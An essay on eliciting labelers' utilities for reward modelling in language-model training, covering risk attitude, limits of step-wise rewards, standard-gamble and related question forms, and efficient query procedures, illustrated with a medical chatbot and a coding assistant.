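*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes a good case for looking at behaviour to learn how strong a preference is. If I get out of bed because duty calls, it makes little sense to insist that my desire to stay was stronger, unless there is some further explanation. But my getting up shows only which motive was stronger, and we want to know by how much. In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Rakesh Sarin gives a condition for reading u as strength of preference. If a coin toss decides which of two responses a user gets, the size of an improvement on heads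 must not depend on what the user gets on tails. A labeler might well violate this condition. Replacing C with B on heads could matter more to her if tails gives A, because the change then removes the only chance of a dangerous error. Dyer and Sarin note that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't rule out such a judgement.

### Risk as a separate concern

Dyer and Sarin's cautious labeler still maximises expected utility. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person needn't do even that. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, adds a risk function r to a person's utilities and probabilities. A gamble that gives the better of two outcomes with chance p is worth

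u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)).

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that happens half the time gets a quarter of its full weight. With more outcomes, each improvement over the next-worst outcome is weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. Psychologists use the same kind of formula to describe probability weighting, but Buchak's person judges the chances correctly and cares less about improvements that happen only in the luckier cases.

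With C at 0 and A at 1, an indifference probability of p now gives B a utility of r(p) instead of p. If a labeler with r(p) = p² is indifferent at 0.97, B's utility is 0.941. The labeler in the coding example might value every hour equally and have r(0.5) = 1/3. A single gamble can't distinguish this from a curved utility function.

If we record 0.97 as B's utility anyway, we still correctly predict every choice between B and a gamble on A and C, but our predictions of other choices can be wrong. Suppose half of all prompts are easy, and two systems both give A on those. On hard prompts, the cautious system always gives B, while the bold one gives A 96% of the time and C 4% of the time.

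| | Cautious system | Bold system |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, expected utility with B at 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Any prompt, expected utility with B at 0.97 | 0.985 | 0.980 |
| Hard prompt, risk-weighted with r(p) = p² | 0.941 | 0.922 |
| Any prompt, risk-weighted with r(p) = p² | 0.956 | 0.960 |

The risk-weighting labeler prefers the cautious system when she knows the prompt is hard, but the bold one when she doesn't yet know whether it will be easy or hard. Defenders of expected utility consider this reversal irrational. The systems do equally well on easy prompts, so by the independence axiom those prompts shouldn't affect her choice. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) point to a weaker requirement that they find much harder to reject: which option is better given some event shouldn't depend on whether the event has happened or is only possible.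 The labeler violates this requirement too, because she would deploy the bold system and then want to overrule it every time a hard prompt arrived.

Buchak answers that people may reasonably care about features of a whole gamble, such as its worst case or its spread, that no single outcome contains. Expected-utility theorists often reply that if taking a risk leaves someone anxious or regretful, that feeling is part of the outcome and should count in its utility. I don't think this covers every case, since someone can care about the spread without feeling anything about it afterwards. Whether or not the reversal in the table is rational, a standard training objective can't reproduce it, because maximising expected reward always obeys independence.

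### What a trained system inherits

If a system gives one response and receives one reward for it, using the labeler's utilities as rewards is enough to copy her attitude to risk. Adding up rewards over many steps is more restrictive.

Suppose the coding assistant works through several tasks, and the labeler gives two saved hours a utility of 0.81. The first saved hour adds 0.5 to utility, while the third adds only 0.19, raising it from 0.81 to 1. If the reward depends only on the current step, and the assistant's record of its state doesn't include the hours already saved, the reward for saving an hour can't be 0.5 in one case and 0.19 in the other.

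Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, use risk aversion as one of three counterexamples to Richard Sutton's claim that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. A theorem in their longer paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), covers two reward functions with the same fixed discount rate of at least 0.5. If the two rank all conceivable courses of behaviour alike, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit. No reward function can therefore have returns that are a logarithm, a power or any other increasing curve of another's returns, except in trivial cases. A labeler who prefers a return of 5 for sure to an even chance of 11 or nothing may have consistent preferences that no such reward expresses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still gives her a utility for each whole course of behaviour, but that utility need not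 be a discounted sum of rewards for single steps.

One solution is to let the reward depend on the past. Bowling and colleagues point out that this requires only von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The reward for each step is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. When these rewards are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the utility of the full history. Skalse and Abate allow for this when each state can be reached by only one path, but object that building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and that the result won't transfer to a different one. This objection seems weak for chatbots, because a reward model can score the whole conversation at the end, so nobody has to work out the step rewards by hand. It seems stronger for a robot that keeps no record of its past, or for an agent whose history is too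 long to take into account.

The discount can also vary from step to step. Suppose saving one hour earns a reward of 0.5, saving two earns 0.81, and each hour saved multiplies all later rewards by 0.62. Saving one hour and then two gives 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.81, or about 1. The opposite order gives 0.81 + 0.62² × 0.5, also about 1. So a step-by-step reward can express this labeler's caution if the discount varies, although Skalse and Abate's theorem rules this out for a fixed discount.

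It works because her utilities lie on an exponential curve, so the hours already saved never affect which further gambles she would take. Bowling and colleagues prove that rewards with variable discounts require exactly this kind of independence from the past, if the discounts may also exceed 1. For many people, though, past gains do affect which risks they take. A programmer who has already made her deadline may try a risky rewrite she would have refused an hour earlier. To copy her attitude, the system's state has to include how much time it has saved.

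Bowling and colleagues illustrate risk with a different goal, the average return minus a penalty for its variance. Chance first gives the system 0 or 1, and the system then chooses to receive another 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it always chooses the opposite of what it first received, so its total is always 1. This requires memory, but it is an odd model of caution, because after receiving 1 the system turns down another 1 just to keep its total predictable. Nobody who prefers higher totals and maximises expected utility would do that.

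### Copying or removing the labeler's caution

A developer with both u and v has to choose between them. In the medical example, answering gives A 95% of the time. If the developer uses the reward from gambles, B is worth 0.97 and the system should refer the patient. If the developer uses the reward from strength of preference, B is worth 0.9 and the system should answer. Both rewards come from the same labeler, so the choice only determines whether the system copies her attitude to risk.

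The strongest reason to remove risk attitude is that a deployed system takes the same kind of gamble many times. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 independent tasks for a company that values every hour equally. On each task, it can either save one hour for certain or take an even chance of saving three hours or nothing. The safe choice saves 10,000 hours in total. The gamble saves about 15,000, and the total will almost certainly be within 500 of that. A labeler who judges one task at a time and prefers the safe choice would have the company give up a third of those hours to avoid a risk that is tiny across 10,000 tasks.

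Averaging doesn't always help. If one flaw in the model can spoil all 10,000 tasks at once, the company faces one large gamble. If the tasks belong to 10,000 programmers who each need an hour to make a meeting, about half of them will miss it, even if the total looks good. This second problem comes from the value of the first hour rather than from risk attitude, so the developer should keep it in the reward even when removing caution, by using v instead of hours.

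For decisions that draw on several experts, Dyer and Sarin sensibly suggest getting only strength of preference from the experts, and taking the risk attitude from them as a group or from whoever represents the decision maker. For a medical chatbot, labelers could judge how much better one answer is than another, while patients, or someone accountable to them, decided how much risk to accept. That would be better than inheriting the caution of whoever happened to do the labelling, but it requires a reliable measure v of strength of preference. Without one, I would keep the utilities from gambles, since they at least match choices the labeler actually made.

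## Choosing the outcomes and the form of the question

A labeler reveals a utility only by answering some particular question. For the medical example, she might read this:

> A patient who has just started a blood-pressure medicine feels dizzy and asks a chatbot what to do. Which option would you choose for this patient?
>
> Option 1: The chatbot tells the patient to see a doctor.
>
> Option 2: The chatbot answers the question itself. Out of 100 patients like this one, 90 get a correct, full answer. The other 10 get an error that puts them in hospital for a week. Nobody can tell in advance which group this patient will be in.

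If she picks Option 1, the software raises the 90 and asks again until she finds the options equally good. If this happens at 96, the advice to see a doctor (B) has a utility of 0.96 on a scale where the dangerous error (C) has 0 and the correct answer (A) has 1.

The developer could have used other outcomes in the gamble, said more about what happens to the patient after Option 1, or varied something other than the 90. These choices affect how much we can trust the 0.96.

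### Anchor outcomes

In theory, any two outcomes can serve as anchors, provided one is better than the other. Health economists usually put the zero at death, but *Drop Dead* (2020), a paper from the Office of Health Economics, argues that no theory of measurement or utility requires this. A developer can pick anchors that labelers find easy to think about.

Using the same anchors for every prompt helps, since otherwise each prompt has its own scale. Whitfill and Slocum needed a common unit when they asked people to assign numbers to improvements between responses. One option they tried was to fix the value of one reference improvement at 1 and ask for all other values relative to it.

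With gambles, the step from C to A can be the reference. Suppose one user wants a limerick and another wants medical advice. In one option, the limerick is good, and the patient has a 95% chance of A and a 5% chance of C. In the other, the limerick is bad, but the patient's chance of A is slightly higher. If the labeler is indifferent when that chance is higher by d, the better limerick is worth d times the step from C to A, assuming the limerick matters equally whatever happens to the patient. But d will be tiny. Most people would give up a good limerick to cut the risk of a hospital stay by a hundredth of a percentage point, and few could say whether they would do it for half that. A milder reference, such as the step from a confusing medical answer to a clear one, would make the question easier for labelers.

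A catastrophic anchor causes the same difficulty within a single prompt. Earlier, a labeler was indifferent between C for sure and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of D, the error that kills the patient. If we use A and D as anchors, C has a utility of 0.9, and B has 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.96, or 0.996. A labeler who answers in whole percentages has to give 99% or 100% for B. On the scale from C to A, 99% puts B at 0.90 and 100% puts it at 1. The system that always tries to answer is worth 0.95 on that scale, which is between the two, so whether the system should answer or refer depends only on how the labeler rounds.

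Medical researchers have seen answers pile up in this way. Lalonde, Clarke and colleagues (1999), in *Conventional and Chained Standard Gambles in the Assessment of Coronary Heart Disease*, interviewed 104 people in Montreal: 39 who were healthy, 35 on a diet to lower their cholesterol and 30 with angina, a chest pain caused by heart disease. Each person compared their present health with a gamble between perfect health and immediate death. The median indifference probability was 98.5% among the healthy and 98.3% among those with angina, so the gamble barely distinguished the two groups. When the same people marked their health on a scale from 0 to 100, there was a clear difference, with medians of 95 and 82.5.

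Chaining is meant to keep answers away from 1. The developer picks a middling outcome M that is worse than B but better than C, such as a vague reply that neither helps nor harms the patient. The labeler compares B for sure with a gamble that gives A with chance p₁ and M otherwise. She then compares M for sure with a gamble that gives A with chance p₂ and C otherwise, which makes M's utility p₂. Therefore

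u(B) = p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂.

If she is indifferent at p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.9, B's utility is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, the same as in the direct question, but her mistakes change it less. An error of 0.05 changes u(B) by 0.005 if it is in p₁ and by 0.02 if it is in p₂. The same error in the direct question would change u(B) by 0.05.

This works only if labelers take more risk when the worst outcome is milder, and many people don't. Lalonde and colleagues also tried chained questions, in which the healthy people and the dieters risked angina instead of death, and the angina patients risked heart failure. In the healthy group, the median accepted risk of death was 1.5%, and the median utility of angina was 0.795. Someone whose answers matched both medians should accept about a 7% risk of angina, but the median healthy participant accepted 1%. When the milder outcome replaced death, a third of the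 angina patients and nearly half of the others accepted the same risk as before, and 23% of all participants accepted less. Chaining also bunched the scores even more tightly near the top.

For the chatbot, this is a reason to keep C as the lower anchor and measure D's utility with a separate question. Confusion about rare deaths then affects only D's utility, not the other responses' utilities.

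The wording of the worse anchor may matter too. *The Clinical Utility of Utility Assessment* suggests that people might look less risk-averse if the gamble's bad outcome were death in one week instead of "dying immediately". If the worse outcome were just "a dangerous error", each labeler would imagine a different disaster, so the question above specifies a week in hospital.

### What happens after the response

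Option 1 stops at the chatbot's advice, so the labeler has to guess whether the patient will follow it. This makes the "sure" outcome, B, a gamble with probabilities she supplies herself. Suppose she gives a utility of 0.99 to a patient who promptly sees a doctor and 0.4 to one who ignores the advice and gets worse. If she thinks 95% of patients would go, B is worth 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.96, and referring patients comes out better than answering them. If she thinks 70% would go, B is worth 0.81 and answering comes out better, although her values haven't changed.

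Comparisons of short clips have the same problem. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, describe a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and receives a small penalty for each step. One clip shows a single step to the left, and the other shows two steps along a different route. On the rewards in the clips alone, the single step is better, because its penalty is 1 instead of 2. But a labeler who thinks the left edge is a dead end will choose the longer clip, while one who thinks the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, near the treasure, will choose the shorter one. Similarly, people watching part of a chess game favour the side that captures a queen, even if they only care about who wins.

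Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a clip by the sum of its rewards plus V(s), the value that the labeler expects to follow from the final state s. They simulated two labelers with the same goal on a five-by-five grid, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could pass through walls. They recovered the shared reward function from either labeler's choices by fitting the rewards and V together. With short clips that ended in different places, they needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. V cancels when both clips end in the same state, and the model learned faster from such pairs. Fitting rewards without V can produce the wrong reward function even when the labeler's expectations are accurate.

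Medical outcomes can't all end in the same state, since a patient in hospital isn't in the same position as one who is well. The developer can instead describe each outcome through to its end. Option 1 might become "The patient sees a doctor within two days and gets the right treatment". That outcome has a utility of 0.99 for this labeler. The developer can work out B's utility from that figure, the utility of ignored advice, and data on how many patients follow the advice. Decision analysts already divide the work this way. They often get the probabilities from experts and the utilities from the client, as Wakker and Deneffe explain in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996).

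Labelers' choices may also depend on how competent they think the system is. A fast route along a cliff is best for a car that drives perfectly but terrible for one that doesn't. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. Participants then compared pairs of new clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Those who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they felt extremely confident about.

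Stating the error rate in the gamble removes some of this guesswork, because the labeler no longer has to estimate how often the chatbot is wrong, though she may not believe the stated rate. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labelers a representative sample of the system's behaviour before they answer, and warn that a selective sample would manipulate them.

Labelers also need to know what to judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a delivery game in which one route might collect more points on screen while another showed better decisions. They taught some participants to add up the points and others to judge how far each route fell short of the best possible play. Each group's choices moved towards the rule it had learned, but only the simpler rule, adding up points, carried over to a new game. For the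 chatbot, the instructions should say whether to judge the patient's health or the quality of the advice, since bad advice sometimes does no harm.

A developer could remove chance from the question by describing many patients at once. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a long course of behaviour can serve as a gamble, with the share of time spent in each state replacing its probability. A labeler could compare 100 patients whom the chatbot refers to a doctor with 96 who get correct answers and 4 who get dangerous errors. If she values a group by adding up what happens to its members, her answer gives the same ratio of differences as the gamble would. It doesn't include her attitude to risk for a single patient, so this question suits a developer who wants to leave that out.

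### The standard gamble in health economics

The example question is a standard gamble, which decision analysts also call the probability-equivalent method. The developer could keep the same outcomes and use any of four forms. In the table, x, X, r and R are outcomes that come in amounts, with X better than x and R better than r.

| Form | The labeler compares | What changes until she is indifferent |
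|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | B for sure, with A at chance p and otherwise C | The chance p |
| Certainty equivalent | x for sure, with A at a fixed chance p and otherwise C | The sure outcome x |
| Lottery equivalent | B at a fixed chance s and otherwise C, with A at chance q and otherwise C | The chance q |
| Trade-off method | X at a fixed chance p and otherwise r, with x at chance p and otherwise R | The outcome X |

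The form of the question matters because people reveal different utilities in different forms, as experiments such as those in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* found. An ideal expected-utility maximiser would reveal the same utilities in every form.

In the standard gamble, B's utility is the indifference probability p, here 0.96. The outcomes can be anything a labeler can rank, including passages of text, because the probability provides the fine gradations. Each answer gives one utility and doesn't depend on earlier answers. However, labelers have to distinguish a 95% chance from a 97% chance and compare a risk with a certainty. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, suggests that people treat the sure outcome, B, as their starting point, so A looks like a gain and C like a loss.

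Health economists have the most practical experience with this form. They use it to put numbers on states of health, with full health at 1 and death at 0. Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *The Corrective Approach*, give the example of someone who would accept at most a 10% risk of immediate death to cure moderate back pain permanently. Life with that pain then has a utility of 0.9. Multiplying a state's utility by the years spent in it gives quality-adjusted life years, the usual measure of what a treatment achieves, so ten years with that pain count as nine. According to the York Health Economics Consortium's guide *Standard gamble* (2016), many people consider the method the most appropriate one for decisions that involve risk, because it follows von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

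The interviews involve a good deal of explanation. In the *Standard Gamble Interview Script*, the respondent first ranks the states of health. The interviewer then brings out a "chance board" with the state of health on the left and the gamble on the right. The gamble is shown as a circle, with the chance of perfect health in yellow and the chance of death in blue. The interviewer also explains that out of every 100 patients, 90 recover and 10 die, and nobody knows beforehand who will recover. A practice case concerns a leg injury and a risky operation. To check that the respondent understands, the interviewer sets the circle to half yellow and half blue and asks where a spinning arrow would probably stop. Lalonde and colleagues instead used a picture of 100 faces and shaded one face for each 1% of risk.

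The script's opening questions also test whether respondents understand the task. With a 100% chance of perfect health, everyone should take the gamble, so if a respondent refuses, the interviewer asks why. With a 100% chance of death, almost everyone should prefer the state of health. If a respondent chooses death, the interviewer asks whether they really mean it and records the answer. A chatbot developer could use the same two questions to catch labelers who have misread the options.

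Some respondents do mean it. For a state worse than death, no gamble between full health and death is bad enough to match it, so the interviewer has to rearrange the question and offer death for sure against a gamble between full health and the bad state. If the respondent is indifferent when the chance of full health is p, the arithmetic that earlier put the fatal error D at −9 gives

u = −p / (1 − p).

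A p of 0.6 gives −1.5 and a p of 0.99 gives −99. The scale has no lower limit, and small differences in the answer can become very large differences in utility. Some researchers avoid this by giving every such state a score of 0, as Lalonde and colleagues did on their rating scale. But this makes the worst outcomes look better than people think they are, so it would be a bad shortcut for a system that must avoid disasters.

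Policy-makers usually rely on questionnaires that describe a patient's health under a few headings, and look up a value for each combination of answers, rather than commissioning new gambles for each treatment. Lipman and colleagues report that the values for one such system, the SF-6D, come from standard gambles. Those for another, the EQ-5D, often come from the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as a longer life with an illness.

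### Varying the sure outcome

A developer who doubts that labelers can tell 95% from 97% can fix the probability p and vary the sure outcome instead. The certainty equivalent x, which is the sure outcome a labeler values as much as the gamble, then has a utility of p.

Even chances are easy to picture, and they are enough to measure the whole curve. In the coding example, an even chance of saving three hours or none gave one hour a utility of 0.5. The next question can offer the same labeler an even chance of saving one hour or none. If saving 26 minutes for sure is just as good, 26 minutes has a utility of 0.25. If an even chance of saving one hour or three is as good as saving an hour and 46 minutes for sure, that amount has a utility of 0.75. Each round halves the gaps in utility between measured points. But each new question uses earlier answers, so an error in the first answer affects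 all the others.

The method requires sure outcomes that vary by small degrees, such as hours. Written replies don't vary in a way that a labeler can adjust with a slider. For the medical question, the sure outcome could be a referral with an adjustable wait for a doctor. If the gamble gives A with a 96% chance and C otherwise, and the labeler would accept a wait of up to two days instead, a referral with a two-day wait has a utility of 0.96. This answers a slightly different question from the original, but perhaps a more useful one, because waits differ between patients.

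### Risk on both sides

Both of these forms put a certainty beside a risk, and people seem to treat certainty as special. McCord and de Neufville proposed a way round this in *Lottery Equivalents* (1986). Their labeler compares one gamble with another that has the same worst outcome. Suppose one option gives B with a 50% chance and C otherwise, while the other gives A with chance q and C otherwise. Since C has a utility of 0, indifference means that

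0.5 × u(B) = q × u(A), so u(B) = q / 0.5.

The labeler who puts B at 0.96 is indifferent when q is 48%. This means she would accept two extra dangerous errors among 100 patients so that the others get A instead of B.

*Lottery Equivalents* lists three faults that this form avoids. The older forms gave utilities that depended on which probabilities the analyst used. Those that chained their answers passed on errors and sometimes magnified them. They also changed the range of outcomes from one question to the next. *Uncertainty Equivalents* (Andreoni and Sprenger, 2010) provides some support for keeping the options away from certainty. In its experiment, expected utility described choices well when both options were risky, but failed near certainty for about 40% of participants.

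Dividing by 0.5 doubles every error, though. A q of 47% gives B a utility of 0.94 and a q of 48% gives 0.96, so a difference of one percentage point again determines whether the system should answer or refer. Starting with B at 75% would enlarge each error by only a third, but it would bring the gamble closer to certainty again.

Labelers still need to weight probabilities at their actual values. For example, the labeler who weights a chance p as p² gives 0.97 in the standard gamble, although B's utility is 0.941. In a lottery equivalent she is indifferent when q² = 0.5² × 0.941, which makes q 0.485 and again gives B a utility of 0.97. Putting risk on both sides helps people whose judgement is distorted mainly near certainty, but it doesn't help someone like her.

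### Trading one difference against another

Wakker and Deneffe wanted a method that would work even if people distort probabilities or don't know them. Their participants imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. With the worse disease, the common operation gave 5 more years of life and the new one gave 2. With the other disease, the common operation gave 6 years. Participants said how many years the new operation would have to give with the other disease to make up for giving 3 fewer years with the worse one. The average answer was 11.3 years.

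Let w be the weight that a participant puts on having the milder disease. For someone who gives the average answer, indifference means that

w × u(11.3) + (1 − w) × u(2) = w × u(6) + (1 − w) × u(5),

which we can rearrange as

w × (u(11.3) − u(6)) = (1 − w) × (u(5) − u(2)).

The next question replaced the 6 with each participant's answer and kept everything else the same. The average answer was 17.0 years. Since the right-hand side hasn't changed, the step from 11.3 to 17.0 years must be worth exactly as much as the step from 6 to 11.3. Two more rounds gave averages of 23.1 and 31.5. If we set the utility of 6 years to 0 and that of 31.5 years to 1, the amounts in between have utilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The first step was 5.3 years and the last was 8.4, but both added the same utility, so extra years were worth less as they accumulated.

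The result does not depend on the value of w, which can be the true probability, a distorted one or a guess, as long as it stays the same across questions. Wakker and Deneffe gave participants only a rough idea of the chances, and suggest that an interviewer could even say "probably". In some theories the weight depends on whether an outcome is the better or the worse one in its gamble. To keep the weight constant under those theories, the reference amounts, here 2 and 5 years, should both be below all the amounts being measured or both be above them.

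This protection makes the task more demanding, because the labeler has to read two gambles each time. Wakker and Deneffe's participants found this hard at first. The researchers excluded nine of the 54 people who valued years of life for inconsistent or missing answers, and four more because no number of years would have satisfied them in the final round. Across this experiment and a similar one about money, 16 of 81 participants took the shortcut of keeping the steps equal. Errors also build up along the chain. If each answer adds an independent error of the same typical size, the total error in the ninth answer is about three times that in the first. Repeating part of the sequence with different reference amounts helps to catch errors.

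A later proposal, *Equal Tails*, gives the two options in each question the same range of outcomes. With this change, certainty equivalents and lottery equivalents gave results consistent with those of the trade-off method. A developer who wants a simpler question might still keep some of the protection.

The bigger obstacle for language models is that the trade-off method, like the certainty equivalent, needs outcomes that vary continuously. A prompt may have thousands of possible responses, but no labeler can search through them for the one that exactly makes up for a loss. The developer can instead apply the method to a quantity that does vary continuously, such as days of illness, and then ask labelers how many days would be as bad as each response's consequences. This second question involves no probabilities, but it requires labelers to compare very different kinds of harm. Where no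 such quantity fits, as with most written answers, the developer has to use the standard gamble or the lottery equivalent and deal with distorted probabilities in some other way.

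## Finding the indifference point with few questions

A labeler may struggle to state her indifference probability directly, because people find it extremely difficult to put exact numbers on the strength of their preferences (Regan and Boutilier, 2012, *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*). Her answer can also conflict with her choices. *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists* (Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland, 2018) recounts experiments since the 1970s in which the values people stated for gambles systematically disagreed with their choices between them.

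A yes-or-no choice is easier for the labeler. If she prefers B for sure to a gamble with a 90% chance of A, B's utility is at least 0.9. If she prefers the gamble, B's utility is at most 0.9. Her answer bounds her indifference probability, so she never has to name it, as Braziunas and Boutilier (2012) point out in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*. The developer then has to choose the probability of A in the next gamble.

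### Bisection

Bisection always offers the chance in the middle of the remaining range. Suppose the labeler's indifference probability is 0.96 and she makes no mistakes.

| Question | Chance of A in the gamble | Her choice | Remaining range for B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | B | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 75% | B | 0.75 to 1 |
| 3 | 87.5% | B | 0.875 to 1 |
| 4 | 93.8% | B | 0.938 to 1 |
| 5 | 96.9% | Gamble | 0.938 to 0.969 |
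| 6 | 95.3% | B | 0.953 to 0.969 |
| 7 | 96.1% | Gamble | 0.953 to 0.961 |

Each answer halves the range, so after seven answers it is 1/128 wide, which is less than 0.01.

If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all seven are right only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the time. The size of the error in B depends on which answer is wrong. A mistake on question 7 puts B between 0.961 and 0.969, which hardly matters. A mistake on question 1 leaves a range from 0 to 0.5. Bisection never goes back to a half it has discarded, so even if the labeler answers the other six questions correctly, B ends up just below 0.5. The developer could ask every question twice, and a third time if the two answers differ. This raises the chance of getting all seven right to 82%, but takes about 15 questions on average.

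An error rate of 10% is realistic. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people facing the same risky choice again choose the same option about 75–85% of the time. If every answer is equally likely to be wrong and errors are independent, the error rate is between 8% and 15%. At 15%, all seven answers would be right about a third of the time.

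In practice, people make more errors when the gamble is close to their indifference point. Chen and Liu model this by adding a random error to each option's expected utility, which gives the Bradley–Terry curve with expected utility in place of reward. Suppose a labeler errs 10% of the time when the stated chance is 0.05 away from her indifference probability. Under this model, she would get the first three questions in the table right 98% of the time, but would get each of the last three wrong at least 40% of the time. Her judgement isn't precise enough for those questions, so it would be better to stop earlier, or to keep every answer and fit a model to all of them at once.

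Ignoring errors can also bias the result. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that failing to account for inattention shifts the median person's measured risk aversion by 50% on one complex but commonly used kind of task.

### How the search procedure shifts the answers

Health researchers more often use titration, which lowers the chance of the better outcome in small steps until the respondent switches. Another procedure, ping-pong, alternates between high and low chances, such as 99%, 10%, 98% and 20%, closing in on the indifference point from both sides. Both procedures would give the same utility for a labeler who never made mistakes.

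*The effect of search procedures on utility elicitations* (Lenert, Cher and Goldstein, 1998) tested this in a randomised trial. Healthy volunteers judged life with severe anaemia or chronic bone pain from Gaucher's disease, using one of two computer programs that differed only in the search procedure. Average utilities were 0.10 to 0.15 higher with titration than with ping-pong. The difference persisted when the volunteers repeated the task in the second and third weeks, with no sign that their answers were converging. Lenert and colleagues concluded that the questioning may partly create the utilities it is meant to measure.

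Simple mistakes might explain part of the difference. Suppose someone's indifference probability is 80%, and titration starts at 100% and falls one percentage point at a time. She has to answer about 20 questions correctly to get there. With a 10% error rate, she would do so only 12% of the time. Otherwise she would switch too early, and her measured utility would be too high.

Economists usually prefer a price list, which shows all the choices on one page. Each row might offer B for sure on the left and a gamble on the right, with the gamble's chance of A falling from 100% in the first row to 70% in the last. The row where the labeler switches from the gamble to B gives her indifference probability. A list is quick, and she can see whether her answers are consistent. But people tend to switch near the middle of a list, so the choice of rows can influence the result.

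People can answer the same choice differently when it appears in a list. Freeman and colleagues offered online workers $3 for sure or an 80% chance of $4. Only 23% took the gamble when they saw this choice separately, but 45% took it when it was one row in a list of 26. When both options were risky, with a 50% chance of $3 against a 40% chance of $4, the figures were 30% and 38%, which was not a significant difference.

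Freeman and colleagues suspected that the payment scheme caused the effect. Participants knew that the computer would pick one row at random to pay, so choosing the sure $3 in a single row no longer guaranteed them $3. Freeman and Mayraz (2018) tested this explanation in *Why Choice Lists Increase Risk Taking* by offering 1,560 people a choice between $1 for sure and an 85% chance of $1.40. Of the people who saw only this choice, 23% took the gamble, compared with 41% of those who saw it in an ordinary list. A third group saw the list but knew in advance that only this row would count, and 35% of them took the gamble. So most of the effect came from seeing the list, and it would probably also occur with unpaid questions about patients. Labelers who accept the gamble more readily have lower indifference probabilities, which would lower B's utility and favour the system that answers.

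The list may not be at fault. Freeman and Mayraz suggest that people are unsure what they want, choose cautiously at first, and work out their preferences by thinking through several related choices. If so, a list might reveal better-informed preferences than a single question. But if practice were all that people needed, the answers from Lenert's volunteers should have moved closer together over three weeks, and they didn't.

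Freeman and colleagues recommend giving some participants a single choice from the list as a check, and a developer could easily do this with labelers. The developer could also use lists only for lottery equivalents, where both options are risky. Some of Freeman's participants first answered separate questions that closed in on their switching point, then saw a completed list that they could correct. This would let a labeler correct an early mistake, but the list would still affect her answers.

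### Stopping when the decision is clear

The medical developer only needs to know whether B's utility is above or below 0.95, not its value to within 0.01. In the table, the labeler's sixth answer puts B above 0.953, so the system should refer regardless of how she answers the seventh question.

The software could instead ask only the question at 95% and, to guard against mistakes, repeat it until the labeler has chosen one option two more times than the other. With a 10% error rate, this takes 2.4 questions on average and gives the wrong result about 1% of the time. A labeler whose indifference probability is 0.96 may err more often because the question is so close, but a wrong decision then lowers expected utility by only 0.01.

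Regan and Boutilier apply this reasoning to systems that act over many steps. They start with a lower and an upper bound on the reward r(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The software asks bound queries of the form "Is r(s, a) at least b?", which a labeler can answer as a standard gamble. If the worst step is worth 0 and the best is worth 10, "Is this step worth at least 7?" becomes a choice between this step for sure and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best step and a 30% chance of the worst. She has to judge the step without considering where it leads, a difficulty that Regan and Boutilier acknowledge but don't solve.

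At any point, many reward functions still fit the answers. Call this set 𝓡, and let V(π, r) be the expected return of a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, when the reward function is r. Regan and Boutilier choose a policy in three stages:

regret(π, r) = max over π′ of V(π′, r) − V(π, r)

max regret(π) = max over r in 𝓡 of regret(π, r)

minimax regret = min over π of max regret(π)

A policy's regret under a reward function is how much less reward it earns than the best policy for that function. Its maximum regret is its highest regret under any reward function that fits the labeler's answers. The developer picks the policy with the smallest maximum regret and stops asking questions once that regret is low enough.

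In the medical example, B's utility could initially be anything from 0 to 1. Answering could lose at most 0.05, if B is worth 1, while referring could lose 0.95, if B is worth 0, so the system should answer. After the fourth question in the table, B is known to be worth at least 0.9375. Referring can now lose at most 0.0125 and answering can still lose 0.05, so the system should refer. A developer willing to risk a loss of 0.02 can stop there. The more common cautious rule, which picks the policy with the best worst-case value, would still have the system answer, even though referring could be worth as much as 1, because answering is worth 0.95 whatever B's utility is and referring might be worth only 0.9375.

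Regan and Boutilier first tried asking about the reward with the widest gap between its bounds. Their better method multiplies each reward's gap by how often a policy takes the step that earns it, counting later visits less. It computes this product for the current minimax-regret policy and for the rival policy that would cause it the most regret, then asks about the step with the largest product. If neither policy takes a step, learning its reward won't reduce the regret. The value b is always the middle of that reward's remaining range.

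They tested this on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, the software found a near-optimal policy in under 50 questions, fewer than one per reward, and could prove its policy was optimal in under 100. It asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few. About two-thirds of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, because it didn't affect the decision. In a larger problem about sharing computing resources between servers, regret fell almost to zero within 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action.
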